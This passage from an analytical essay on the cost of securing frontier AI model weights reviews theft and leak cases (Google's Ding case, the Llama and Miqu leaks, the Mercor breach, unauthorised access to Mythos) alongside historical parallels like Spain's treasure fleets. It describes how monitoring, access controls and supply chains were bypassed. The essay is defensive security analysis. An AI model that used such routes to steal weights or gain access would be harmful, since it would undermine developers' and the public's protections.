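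Companies can also develop the protection before they need to use it. Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 doesn't by itself slow AI progress, since developers can hold off on using the tools until a model is dangerous or valuable enough to need them. A developer that followed this advice would pay for designs, prototypes and some empty secure space now, and accept slower research only while the threat justified it. The option is worth having only if the company can switch quickly, and its staff would have to learn to work under the new rules just when delays would do the most harm.

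## How have AI and other technical secrets been stolen?

No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known thefts of this kind as of December 2025. Thieves have taken chip designs, staff discussions, training data and older models, and outsiders have used a restricted model without permission. Few of these incidents required the skills that SL5 protects against. In most cases, a company had already given someone access, and that person misused it or let others in.

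### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds with chips bought from other companies, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google.

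Google had guards, badges, two-factor logins and software that logged file transfers. But The Wire China, which followed the trial in detail, reports that Ding's way of copying documents kept the software from recognising them as confidential. His uploads were also hard to spot by hand, because Google logs about six million uploads and downloads a day and his first batch was only 129 files. Spending ten minutes checking one event in every thousand would take 125 people working eight-hour days. At the $500,000 a person assumed in the last section, that would cost over $60 million a year, and Ding's uploads could still have been among the 99.9 per cent that nobody checked.

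In December 2023 Google noticed a later batch of uploads. Ding, who was in China, told an investigator that he wasn't planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile an intern was swiping Ding's badge in California at his request. Google had a system to flag employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, but it didn't flag him. Google searched his full history only three weeks later, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. FBI agents searched his home the day before his one-way flight to China.

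It's hard to say what Google lost. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Their experts testified that the files would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors also said that he copied more files when investors asked for technical details. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the files. Some feedback Ding got in China fits that view. A recruiter told him that Google's systems were so specific to the company that its staff might not adapt well elsewhere, and one investment firm turned down his pitch because it lacked technical detail, although he had been copying files for nearly a year.

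On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

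Ding was sentenced to a day short of a year in prison, two years' supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary the Beijing start-up had offered him. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also fined $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him.

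Tighter access might have reduced what Ding could take. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work involved them, but Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents. Google had authorised Ding to see much of this material for his job, however, so limiting access by role would not have stopped him on its own. An isolated network would have made uploading far harder, but he could still have used what he remembered. When the head of the Beijing start-up asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that after someone leaves a job, it applies to documents but not to knowledge.

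### Leaked weights

Companies have lost control of model weights, though not those of a leading model. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model Llama to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on a public message board. Training the largest version had taken about a million chip-hours, or about $2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Meta probably lost little from the leak, since it was already giving the model to researchers, and in July it let almost anyone download the successor.

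In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Limits on outgoing traffic have to account for such copies, which are smaller and slightly worse than the original. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help trace a leak but can't undo it. In October 2022 hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company, and stole the weights of its image-generating models, which soon circulated online.

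Meta and Mistral relied largely on recipients' promises not to share the model weights, a defence that cost almost nothing. Leading American developers instead keep the weights of their best models in-house and only let outsiders send the models questions.

### A staff forum, a data supplier and a contractor

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its AI technologies. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the breach is not thought to have exposed any training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024 and reported that OpenAI hadn't informed the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual. OpenAI could have split the forum by project so that one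 stolen login exposed less. That would have cost little money, but researchers would have missed some of their colleagues' ideas.

In 2026 hackers may have exposed several AI developers' secrets by attacking Mercor, a supplier that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Mercor did not answer specific questions about those claims. If the gang's figure is right, a traffic limit might have helped, because copying four terabytes at 100 megabits a second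 would take nearly four days.

After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's files may show which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how, so a rival could learn this without attacking the developer. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each supplier only a small part of a project or by doing the work in-house, though it would then have to recruit the experts itself.

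Also in April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find software flaws. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

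The group could use Mythos but did not get its weights. Anthropic can end that kind of access by closing an account, but it could not take back a copied file. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, so the direct loss was small, but the incident showed how hard it is to restrict a model that many people use. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is 95 per cent. With 300 people it is 26 per cent, and with 30 it is 3 per cent. Lindner also inferred that China must already have broken into Mythos, but the only evidence he offered was that an online forum had done so.

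### Chips and the courts

Chip makers have dealt with thefts like Ding's for longer. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC and the Chinese state-backed company Fujian Jinhua with stealing memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. UMC was developing memory technology for Jinhua and had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, who brought files with them. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, 15 per cent of the lowest valuation, and later paid Micron an undisclosed settlement. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 for lack of proof. Jinhua suffered much more from a 2018 order barring American companies from supplying it, which stalled its production within months.

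Individual thieves have paid far less than UMC. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the sentence of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection sensors. The department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports the sentence of Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car secrets from Google. He received a presidential pardon in 2021.

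| Thief | Secrets | Prison sentence | Fine | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | AI chips and data centres | 1 day short of a year | $2,500 or $25,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Levandowski | Self-driving cars | 18 months | $95,000 | $756,499 |
| Gong | Missile-detection sensors | 46 months | $100,000 | $77,408 |

In the contest example, an expected penalty of $1.5 billion replaced much of the defense the owner would otherwise have needed. Only a large company could pay such a penalty. The prospect of a few years in prison at worst may well deter an engineer, but a foreign employer who hires the engineer and never visits the United States has much less to fear.

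### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, lost its main secrets to the Soviet Union despite extreme precautions. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, put whole towns behind fences, and his officers censored mail and divided up the work so that most staff never knew what they were making. The project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945, but its accounts have no separate figure for security. The $37 million listed as government overhead, about 2 per cent of the total, probably leaves out most of the guards, since contractors ran the plants. Dividing up the work also delayed the bomb, according to the physicist Leo Szilard.

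Groves accepted looser rules at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, so that scientists could solve problems together. At least two of them passed information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who came with the British team, worked on the design for detonating a plutonium bomb and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately volunteered his help to Soviet agents in 1944.

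Fuchs needed the secret to do his job, so stricter compartments would hardly have stopped him. Vetting failed because British officials cleared him despite reports of his communist past, and the Americans relied on the British clearance. Stricter vetting would have excluded a very good physicist, and perhaps several others who weren't spies. AI developers who employ many foreign researchers face a similar choice.

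In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a near copy of the American plutonium bomb. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, puts the saving at one to two years. Others think it was smaller, because Soviet scientists rechecked the stolen results and a shortage of uranium limited the project's pace regardless. Similarly, a shortage of chips would limit how much a thief gained from stolen AI research methods.

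### Which defences were missing

The companies haven't published what their failed defences cost, but the cases give some idea of what better ones would have required.

| Case | Route | Defence that failed | Price of a stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Employee | Monitoring of uploads and locations | Tens of millions of dollars a year, or an isolated network and slower work |
| OpenAI forum | Hacker | Access controls on staff discussions | Fewer shared ideas |
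| Llama and Miqu | Approved users | Promises not to share | No copies for outside researchers or customers |
| Mercor | Supplier's software | Trust in a widely used library | Slower software updates, or training data made in-house |
| Mythos | Contractor | Contractor's access controls | Fewer outside testers |
| Micron | Departing employees | Control of files when staff leave | Closer monitoring of engineers |
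| Atomic bomb | Scientists | Vetting | Losing some of the best physicists |

Several of these measures take little money but reduce speed or usefulness, like the security rules in the last section's estimate. But some failures could have been prevented with little money or disruption. Google had already paid for a system that should have caught Ding's badge trick, and an investigator could have found the files in early December by searching a year of his uploads. A company that has not reached SL3 can probably reduce its risk more by making such controls work than by starting on a shielded building.

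### Thefts that nobody hears about

These cases are public because somebody noticed the theft and disclosed it. Google might never have noticed most of Ding's copying without the outside tip. OpenAI kept its breach private for more than a year. The US government never charged Hall, partly because its evidence came from decrypted Soviet cables that it wanted to keep secret, and the public learned his name only in the 1990s.

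Prosecutions leave out even more, because courts can rarely reach a foreign state. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Court records are therefore skewed toward employees who lived in the United States and left obvious traces. If one insider theft in five became public, but only one state hack in fifty, a public record of four insider thefts and one state hack would imply about 20 insider thefts and 50 state hacks. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but they could differ this much, given what RAND's experts said about secret state attacks.

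Other errors overstate what was stolen or how much it was worth. Prosecutors and victims have reason to value stolen secrets highly, as the estimates of $400 million to $8.75 billion for Micron's files suggest. Extortion gangs exaggerate what they hold.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful state would run a stolen model in secret. The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 are slightly better evidence, because a company that already had an American model's weights would have less need to query it millions of times. This applies only to the companies accused and the models they queried.

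Late discovery matters more for weights than for most secrets. Google discovered Ding's copying 19 months after it began. If the cost of replacing a model halves every eight months, it falls by about four-fifths in 19 months, so a thief of weights who stayed hidden that long could have used them for most of the time they were valuable.

### East Germany's own records

One way to avoid the bias is to study the thief's records instead of the victim's. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files in 1990, but a database listing what its informants had sent survived. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used it to match information received between 1970 and 1989 to particular industries. They compared this information with the gap in total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from given amounts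 of labour and capital) between West and East Germany.

The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. Spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would exaggerate the effect, but the result held up when they accounted for several other ways technology could have crossed the border. East Germany remained far behind the West despite espionage on this scale.

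Relatively few high-quality items produced most of East Germany's gains, so the number of files a thief takes is a poor measure of the loss. Ding copied thousands of pages and apparently did nothing with them, while Fuchs's description of one bomb helped Moscow far more. The gains were also larger in East German industries that were already close to the West German level, where engineers presumably knew how to use what they received. A stolen training method is therefore probably worth most to a rival developer that is only a few months behind.

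An organization that knew which few assets mattered most could guard those heavily and give the rest ordinary protection. In AI, the most valuable assets are probably current model weights and a handful of unpublished training methods. But researchers need these for their daily work, and they may not know until later which methods were important.

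## What did Spain pay to guard its treasure fleets?

Spain knew that its most important assets were the gold and silver its ships carried from American mines to Seville from the 1520s. French, English and Dutch raiders knew roughly when the ships sailed and where they would make landfall. Merchants paid for the escorts through a levy on the cargo, so royal officials had to record the cost of protection as a percentage. These records cover more than a century, and no AI company has published a comparable figure.

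### How the convoys worked

*Trade and Navigation between Spain and the Indies* (Haring, 1918) traces the system to 1521, when French raiders took two treasure ships and the king taxed arriving cargoes to pay for a patrol. The patrol didn't help much. In 1523 a French privateer, Jean Florin, seized treasure from Mexico while Spanish warships were escorting it home. In 1537 the Crown began sending warships to America and back, and it made yearly escorted fleets compulsory from 1564, according to The Spectator (1918).

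One fleet sailed to Veracruz in Mexico. The other went to Cartagena, in what is now Colombia, and to Panama, where it collected silver from Peru. The system worked roughly like this:

1. Treasury officials in the American port signed a register of everything on board, which had to be sworn before a notary.
2. The ships crossed together. A contract of 1627 required eight galleons of at least 600 tons for the Panama fleet, with about 900 soldiers and 1,100 seamen, ready to sail by 20 March each year. The Mexican fleet got two.
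3. In Seville, all precious metal went to the House of Trade, the royal agency that ran commerce with America.
4. Officials worked out what the escort had cost, divided it by the value of the registered cargo, and took that percentage from each owner. This levy was the avería. The king paid it on his own silver too.

Delays also cost merchants money. In 1552 they waited at the mouth of Seville's river for most of the year, and their cargoes spoiled, while officials argued about the escort. Officials held silver from the returning fleets in a royal treasure chamber for two or three months until they had deducted the levy, according to Lamikiz's *The fiscal transformation of the Spanish Carrera de Indias in the 17th century* (2024). If a merchant could earn 10 per cent a year on his money, a three-month wait cost him 2.5 per cent of the silver's value.

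### The price of an escort

| Period | Avería |
|---|---|
| 1528 | 5% |
| 1552–53 | about 2% |
| 1554–55 | about 5% |
| 1563–64 | about 1% |
| 1587 | 4% |
| 1596 | 7% |
| 1600–27 | 6% |
| 1630 | 31.5% |
| 1632 | 35.5% |
| 1653 | 99% |
| 1656 | 49% |

In the sixteenth century the levy mostly rose and fell with the danger at sea. Peace with France in 1559 helped cut the cost of an escort from 37.6 million maravedís in 1555–56 to 10.9 million in 1559–60. (The maravedí was a small unit of account, with 375 to a ducat and 272 to a silver peso.) The 1596 rate reflects a naval war with England.

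By Haring's figures, the escort for the fleet of 1537–38 cost 12.7 million maravedís, or about 34,000 ducats, and the fleet brought back about 750,000 ducats for the king and 230,000 for private owners. Protection therefore cost about 3.5 per cent of the treasure. The true share was probably a little lower, because this calculation leaves out other cargo and any unregistered silver.

The larger fleets of the next century cost more to guard. In 1626 the bullion from Mexico and Panama arrived together and was worth about 10.5 million ducats. A 6 per cent levy on that would raise some 630,000 ducats. In 1660 officials put the cost of protecting both fleets at 790,000 ducats.

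### What the escorts could and couldn't stop

Brzezinski, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The vagaries of the sea*, collected the known losses of silver and gold bound for Spain between 1531 and 1810. They found losses in 33 of those 280 years, and less than 5 per cent of ships met with disaster. Adding up their entries to 1660, and subtracting what salvagers recovered, gives these totals:

| Cause | Silver lost by 1660 | Share |
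|---|---|---|
| Storms | 971 tonnes | 63% |
| Navigational errors | 293 tonnes | 19% |
| Capture or combat | 273 tonnes | 18% |

The most famous capture came in 1628, when Piet Heyn, sailing for the Dutch West India Company, caught the Mexican fleet, which had the weaker escort, and took about 81 tonnes of silver off Cuba. In September 1656 English warships captured 51 tonnes near the Spanish coast, and another 123 tonnes sank in the fighting. The English destroyed another fleet at Tenerife in 1657, but the Spaniards had already landed its silver, and Brzezinski and colleagues list no loss for that year.

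Enemies took or sank about 10.7 million pesos before 1660, which would have paid for only ten years of escorts at the 1660 price. Raiders would have taken much more from unguarded ships, but nobody knows how much more, so we can't tell from these figures whether the escorts were worth the money. The best hint comes from Portugal's trade with Brazil. Costa studied loans for Portuguese voyages between 1600 and 1800 and found that interest rates began to fall at about the time convoys were introduced, and approached the rates on safer loans, which suggests that lenders thought the convoys worked.

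Warships couldn't protect treasure from storms, and convoys may have increased the losses by letting each ship carry more. The Crown at first limited how much treasure one ship could carry, and by 1552 the limit was 25,000 gold pesos. Escorted fleets were exempt, and one that returned around 1550 carried an average of 180,000 per ship. Spain lost 189 tonnes of silver in a single storm in 1622, and salvagers recovered only 26.

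The harm spread well beyond the silver's owners. Brzezinski and colleagues compared years with and without unexpected losses of silver and found that losing 1 per cent of Spain's money stock reduced output by about 1 per cent after a year, and that output took about four years to recover. Interest rates rose by one to two percentage points, merchants couldn't get credit to supply weavers with wool and thread, and cloth production fell. A late fleet could also make credit scarce. In November 1553 a Seville merchant wrote that the only credit still available cost 60 per cent a year.

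Their figures for silver arrivals also imply that Spain's yearly output was a little over twice its money stock. So in the worst year alone, a 1 per cent fall in output was worth more than twice the lost silver that caused it. Most of that cost fell on people who had no silver at sea, much as the harm from a stolen AI model could fall mainly on people other than its owner.

### How the levy defeated itself

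Officials spread the whole cost of the escort over the *registered* cargo, but unregistered silver travelled on the same guarded ships, so honest merchants paid for the smugglers' protection. In the historian Frederic Lane's terms, the smugglers earned a protection rent. This weakness in the avería did little damage while rates were low.

If the escort costs a fraction c of all the silver on board and a share u goes unregistered, the levy has to be c/(1 − u). With c at 6 per cent:

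| Silver that escapes registration | Levy on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 94% | 100% |

Suppose smuggling costs 15 per cent of a cargo's value in bribes and the risk of confiscation. Most merchants would then do better to register at a levy of 6 or even 12 per cent. Once smugglers hide more than 60 per cent of the silver, registering costs more than smuggling, and every merchant who stops registering raises the levy for the rest.

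Smuggling existed long before the levy rose sharply. When a flagship sank off southern Spain in 1555, its papers listed 150,000 pesos, and salvagers worked out that it had also carried more than twice that amount in unregistered treasure. Estimates that Lamikiz cites put the unregistered share of returning silver at around 15 per cent in the 1620s, usually above 50 per cent after that, and above 80 per cent in 1641, 1642 and 1646.

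Evasion explains only part of the rise, because the escort also grew, from eight galleons to fourteen for the Panama fleet under a contract of 1633. If that raised c in proportion, from 6 to 10.5 per cent, and two-thirds of the silver went unregistered, the levy would be about 31 per cent, close to the actual rate in 1630. The merchants who had contracted to run the escorts in 1640 went bankrupt after sending out one fleet. By 1653, according to Haring, the Crown was paying over 90 per cent of the levy, on its own silver.

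The Crown tried to win merchants back by lowering the levy. In 1644 it promised that private owners would never pay more than 12 per cent, and in 1649 it cut the rate on gold to 2 per cent. Neither measure had much effect. If the levy had been the main reason for smuggling, a 2 per cent rate should have brought some gold back into the registers. Merchants had other reasons to leave their bullion unregistered. They were afraid of the king, some of the bullion had already evaded the tax at the mine, and some was on its way to foreign suppliers, which Spanish law forbade.

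### What the king took

Silver in the royal treasure chamber was easy for the Crown to seize. Haring lists many occasions on which it did so, usually to pay for a war, and gave the owners annuities in return. The table shows the seizures of at least half a million ducats, along with the first important one he found, in 1523, and the one of 1538:

| Year | Private treasure seized, in ducats |
|---|---|
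| 1523 | 300,000 |
| 1535 | 800,000 |
| 1538 | 230,000 |
| 1553 | 600,000 |
| 1556–57 | 1,600,000 |
| 1621 | over 800,000 (returned within the year) |
| 1629 | 1,000,000 |
| 1630 | 500,000 |
| 1638 | 500,000 |
| 1649 | 1,000,000 |

The escort that cost 3.5 per cent of the fleet's treasure brought the silver home safely, but in 1538 Charles V seized everything that belonged to private owners. In September he promised not to do it again. Five years later his son Philip passed on an order to seize all arriving gold and silver, and told the officials to keep it secret.

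Haring estimates that the Crown seized about 5 million ducats from private owners during Charles V's reign, and the seizures he lists between 1629 and 1649 add another 3.2 million. Foreign enemies took or sank about 7.7 million ducats' worth up to 1660, so the Crown was roughly as great a threat to private owners as raiders were.

The comparison is a little unfair to the king, because he, unlike the raiders, gave merchants annuities in return for their silver. The annuities paid 3 to 6 per cent, but from 1635 the Crown regularly withheld 35 to 65 per cent of the interest on its long-term debt. To a merchant who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, a 5 per cent annuity with half its interest withheld was worth a quarter of the silver he had lost.

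Merchants also needed the cash. According to Brzezinski and colleagues, merchant households in seventeenth-century Toledo had assets of about 2.2 times their net worth, so their debts equaled more than half of their assets. If such a merchant had half his assets on one fleet, a seizure could take all his working capital at once and leave him with an annuity that his creditors might not want. In 1537 the deputies of the Cortes, Castile's parliament, warned that if the seizures continued, nobody would be left to trade with America.

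Between 1592 and 1602 the Crown also charged more than a million ducats of general war costs to the fund that merchants paid into for their convoys' escorts.

### The settlement of 1660

In December 1654 the merchants of Lima told the king they would come back if he never again took private silver and kept the levy to 12 per cent or less. He had promised both before, and the negotiations took more than five years.

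On 31 March 1660 Philip IV ended compulsory registration for fleets coming home and replaced the percentage charge with a fixed 790,000 ducats. The Crown would pay 150,000 and merchant communities in Spanish America the rest, though Seville's merchants took over part of the American share in 1667. Merchants divided their share among themselves in secret, so a trader who declared more silver no longer attracted the king's attention. The silver also stopped going through the treasure chamber.

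One historian quoted by Lamikiz called this "the definitive legalisation of fraud". Lamikiz argues that the Crown had found a way to make its promise credible, since it could no longer easily seize silver that it didn't register or store. I find Lamikiz's reading more convincing as an explanation of why merchants returned, given how little the rate cuts had achieved.

The end of the wars with France and England also made the fleets cheaper to guard. In the following decades the French consul in Cadiz reported between 17.4 and 32 million pesos of treasure per fleet. If both fleets carried that much, the charge of 790,000 ducats (about 1.09 million pesos) came to 2 or 3 per cent of it. Lamikiz thinks reports of this kind were too high, and halving them would put the share at 3 to 6 per cent. Either way, the share was close to what escorts had taken before the crisis. The same charge would have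 taken almost all of the registered silver of 1656–60, which averaged only 1.1 million pesos a year.

The merchants of Peru seldom paid their quota in full, and the Crown looked for money elsewhere. *Sobre las Armadas de Indias* (Díaz Blanco, 2015) shows from the accounts that it sold offices to help pay for the fleets. It also charged merchants for pardons. *Entre manifestaciones e indultos* (2024) traces how, in the 1650s, the Crown moved from pardoning people who declared hidden silver to pardoning whole fleets for a fee. One payment in 1692 was 2.5 million pesos, more than twice the yearly escort charge. Merchants could negotiate these large sums and spread them out, which they couldn't do with a seizure.

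Some evidence suggests that smuggling declined. Díaz Blanco (2024) compared the freight contracts of one ship that sailed to America in 1684 with its tax records and found very little unregistered cargo. But this is only one ship, and outward cargoes had never faced the seizures that led people to smuggle silver.

### What carries over to AI

Silver was expensive to guard mainly because it had to cross an ocean. An escort cost 3.5 to 6 per cent of the treasure for one voyage, while the commercial vault in an earlier section charges 0.12 per cent a year. A company that trains and runs a model in one building doesn't have to move the weights, but a company that serves customers from many data centres does. It can encrypt the weights and send the key separately, so that a thief who intercepts the drive gets nothing useful, whereas Heyn could spend the silver he captured.

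Waiting is worse for AI companies than it was for Spain's silver shippers. A silver bar that missed one convoy and sailed a year later lost its owner only the interest on it. If the cost of replacing a model halves every eight months, a model that waited a year for a secure site would lose about 65 per cent of its replacement cost. Spain could therefore make everyone sail on the same day, but an AI developer mostly can't accept that kind of delay. However, a stolen model also loses value at the same rate for the thief, whereas a raider could hide stolen silver for ten years without it becoming obsolete.

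Spain knew what Heyn had taken, so officials could compare the price of escorts with their losses. An AI company often couldn't make that comparison, because copying a model leaves the original in place. For the same reason, the theft wouldn't cause the kind of credit crisis that followed a lost fleet. AI chips are more like silver, since they travel by road and sea and a thief has to take the chip itself. Unlike silver, though, they go out of date within years.

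Despite these differences, the avería's spiral can happen wherever people pay for protection in proportion to what they declare. If a government guarded AI developers and charged each by the declared value of its models, a developer that understated the value would pay less, and the others would have to make up the difference. Strict security rules that apply only to models above a certain level of ability would have a similar effect, because a developer could avoid the cost by testing less thoroughly or reporting a lower score. A fixed fee would remove the incentive to underreport, but it would be hardest on small developers.

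Something similar could happen inside a company. Researchers who find the secure network slow have a reason to keep notes and code on ordinary laptops, and as more of them do, the company pays the same amount to protect less of its work. Spain threatened smugglers with confiscation for over a century, and most of the silver still went unregistered, so making the secure network faster would probably do more good than punishing people for avoiding it.

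A register of valuable assets can help a government seize them as well as protect them. Spanish officials needed to know what was on each ship to share out the cost of guarding it, and the king could use the same list to see how much he could take. An AI developer that asks a government for protection may likewise have to disclose which models it has, where it keeps them and what they can do. Spain's merchants had received royal promises about their silver since 1538, but they got better terms only when the king agreed to stop inspecting it.

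## Does the cost of defence lead holders to keep models secret?

Spain's merchants hid their silver from the officials who were supposed to protect it. An AI company that finds protection too expensive can more simply choose not to release its best model. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld some of their work in 2026, but mainly because they feared others would misuse it.

### The argument for staying internal

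The case that defence costs lead to secrecy goes like this:

1. Every user, site and employee with access adds a way to lose the asset.
2. Isolation strong enough to keep out a state makes it hard to serve the public.
3. A company that gains more from using a model internally than from selling access to it will therefore not release it.

Adding customers creates less risk of theft than adding sites. Customers receive only a model's answers, not its weights. They can use those answers to train another model (distillation), which securing a building doesn't prevent. But each site that serves customers needs a copy of the weights. *Confidential inference*, a design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, reduces this risk. The weights arrive encrypted, and the site's hardware receives the key only after proving cryptographically which code it is running. A thief would have to get past the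 chip's security as well as the building's. Today's chips can't reliably withstand someone with physical access, so extra sites still add some risk.

The claim about isolation is stronger, because two proposed SL5 designs would not suit a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for internal work, and staff can't write code interactively inside the enclaves that hold the weights. RAND's proposed inference centres allow only limited service.

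But a company could keep its strongest model in an enclave, use it to write training examples, and sell a smaller model trained on them. The public would get a weaker product, and only the stronger model would need the strictest protection.

Whether internal use is worth more than sales depends on how the company funds itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect automated research to become the more valuable use, but research has to lead to something the company can sell. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. Without customers, it would need funding from patient investors, a profitable parent company or a state.

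Keeping a model internal may also save less on defence than it seems to. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use only in-house, notes that OpenAI's rules require extra protection for its most dangerous models during development, whether or not it releases them. Some internal versions have no safeguards, and others are trained to misbehave for research. The essay argues that such models need stronger security than public ones. A company that released nothing would still have to protect its internal models, without customer revenue to help cover the cost.

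### Three strategies compared

| Strategy | Defence cost | Income | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Few copies, but strict isolation and slower research | Faster research, better products later | Yes |
| Service through an interface | More copies, and monitoring for misuse and distillation | Customers' fees | Mostly, since a company can close accounts but can't recall answers |
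| Open release | None for the released weights, though newer models and methods still need guarding | Hosting, support or sales of other products | No |

The choice between serving the public and keeping a model for internal use probably depends more on competition for chips than on the cost of security. The Carnegie figures imply that a one-gigawatt site could earn nearly $24 billion a year by renting out its capacity. A developer should earn at least that much by selling answers, or it would do better to rent out the chips. Even if serving the public added $4 billion a year to the cost of defence, which is the entire middle estimate for securing a research site, the company should serve customers unless internal work on those chips is worth more than $20 billion a year.

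If serving the public added nothing to defence costs, the threshold would be $24 billion, so these costs change the decision only when internal work is worth between $20 billion and $24 billion. With the high estimate of $11 billion in added defence costs, the range is $13 billion to $24 billion. A company that expected $50 billion from internal research would keep the chips for itself even if defence were free. In practice, a company can divide its chips between the two uses, and higher defence costs would change the split.

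Open release costs least for a developer with no lead. In the earlier example of a model with a six-month lead, publishing the weights on the first day would give up nearly all of the lead's $1.2 billion value. Publishing them after six months would cost the owner almost nothing, and the owner could stop guarding the file. This helps explain why the developers of the best open-weight models are generally some months behind the leaders. A leading developer has other reasons to keep an old model closed. The file may reveal its methods, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

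### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published on 7 April, gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason for limiting it to partners that would find and fix flaws in important software. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its security commitments, had not required the restriction. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model, judged the risks credible and the delay reasonable.

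According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations joined the project in June, and each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic said that a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Perhaps it had nearly finished the work, or perhaps it settled for less than it had wanted. Either way, the release depended on controlling what users could do with the model, since nothing suggests that its weights had become easier to guard.

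The US government forced both new models offline on 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, so theft wasn't the stated concern here either.

OpenAI opposed limiting such models to a few partners. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes tiers of access, in which users who accept stricter vetting and monitoring get more capable models with fewer restrictions. The paper treats protection against theft and distillation as a necessary part of wide access. OpenAI followed this approach when it offered versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to vetted defenders.

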